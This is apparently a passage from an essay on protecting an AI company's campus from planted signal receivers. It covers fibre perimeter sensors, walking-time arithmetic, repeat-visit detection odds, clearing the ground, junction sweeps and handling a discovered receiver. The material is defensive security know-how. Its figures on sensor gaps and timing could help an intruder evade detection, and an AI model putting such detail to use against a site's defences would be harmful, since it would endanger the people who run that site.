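Only the sensors are fast enough to protect small secrets, and they must be far enough out to give guards time to respond. A person can walk across a 100-metre strip in a little over a minute, but takes about 12 minutes to walk a kilometre. If the fibre runs along the outer edge of the wider buffer, guards have a fair chance of arriving before a receiver close to the hall has collected signals for three and a half minutes. A fibre along the fence would not detect someone who stops 50 metres outside it. A neighbour's field stays unmonitored unless the neighbour agrees to sensors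 there.

Sensors should also catch the second visit, when someone returns for the disk. If each visit has a 90 percent chance of detection and the chances are independent, one operation in a hundred would go undetected. In practice the chances are not independent, because a person who has found a gap in the sensors will use it again. Patrolling at irregular times and occasionally moving the cameras make it less likely that the same gap will work twice.

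Preparing the ground makes both methods work better. Mowing the strip and removing rocks, stumps and old pipes leaves fewer places to hide a box and gives cameras a clearer view. Soviet border guards raked a strip of bare soil so that it would show footprints, and a campus could do the same cheaply with a tractor. Clearing woodland has drawbacks, though, because trees may weaken signals before they reach a receiver beyond them and help screen the neighbours from the campus.

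The slow instruments are probably best used to follow up on the fast ones. An operator could pay for one thorough junction sweep before sensitive work begins, then rely on sensors, with regular visual searches as a check. When a person turns out to have caused an alarm, the fibre narrows the search to a circle about 20 metres across, which one technician with a junction detector can cover in under 40 minutes.

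An operator that finds a receiver can remove it at once, which stops the collection but warns whoever planted it, or leave it in place to try to identify the people behind it. Russia's security service watched a hollow rock in Moscow that British officers used to exchange data with agents, and in 2006 Russian television broadcast film of people visiting it. An AI company that wanted to try this would need the police or the FBI to run the operation, and would have to stop or move sensitive work in the nearest halls while the receiver was still operating.
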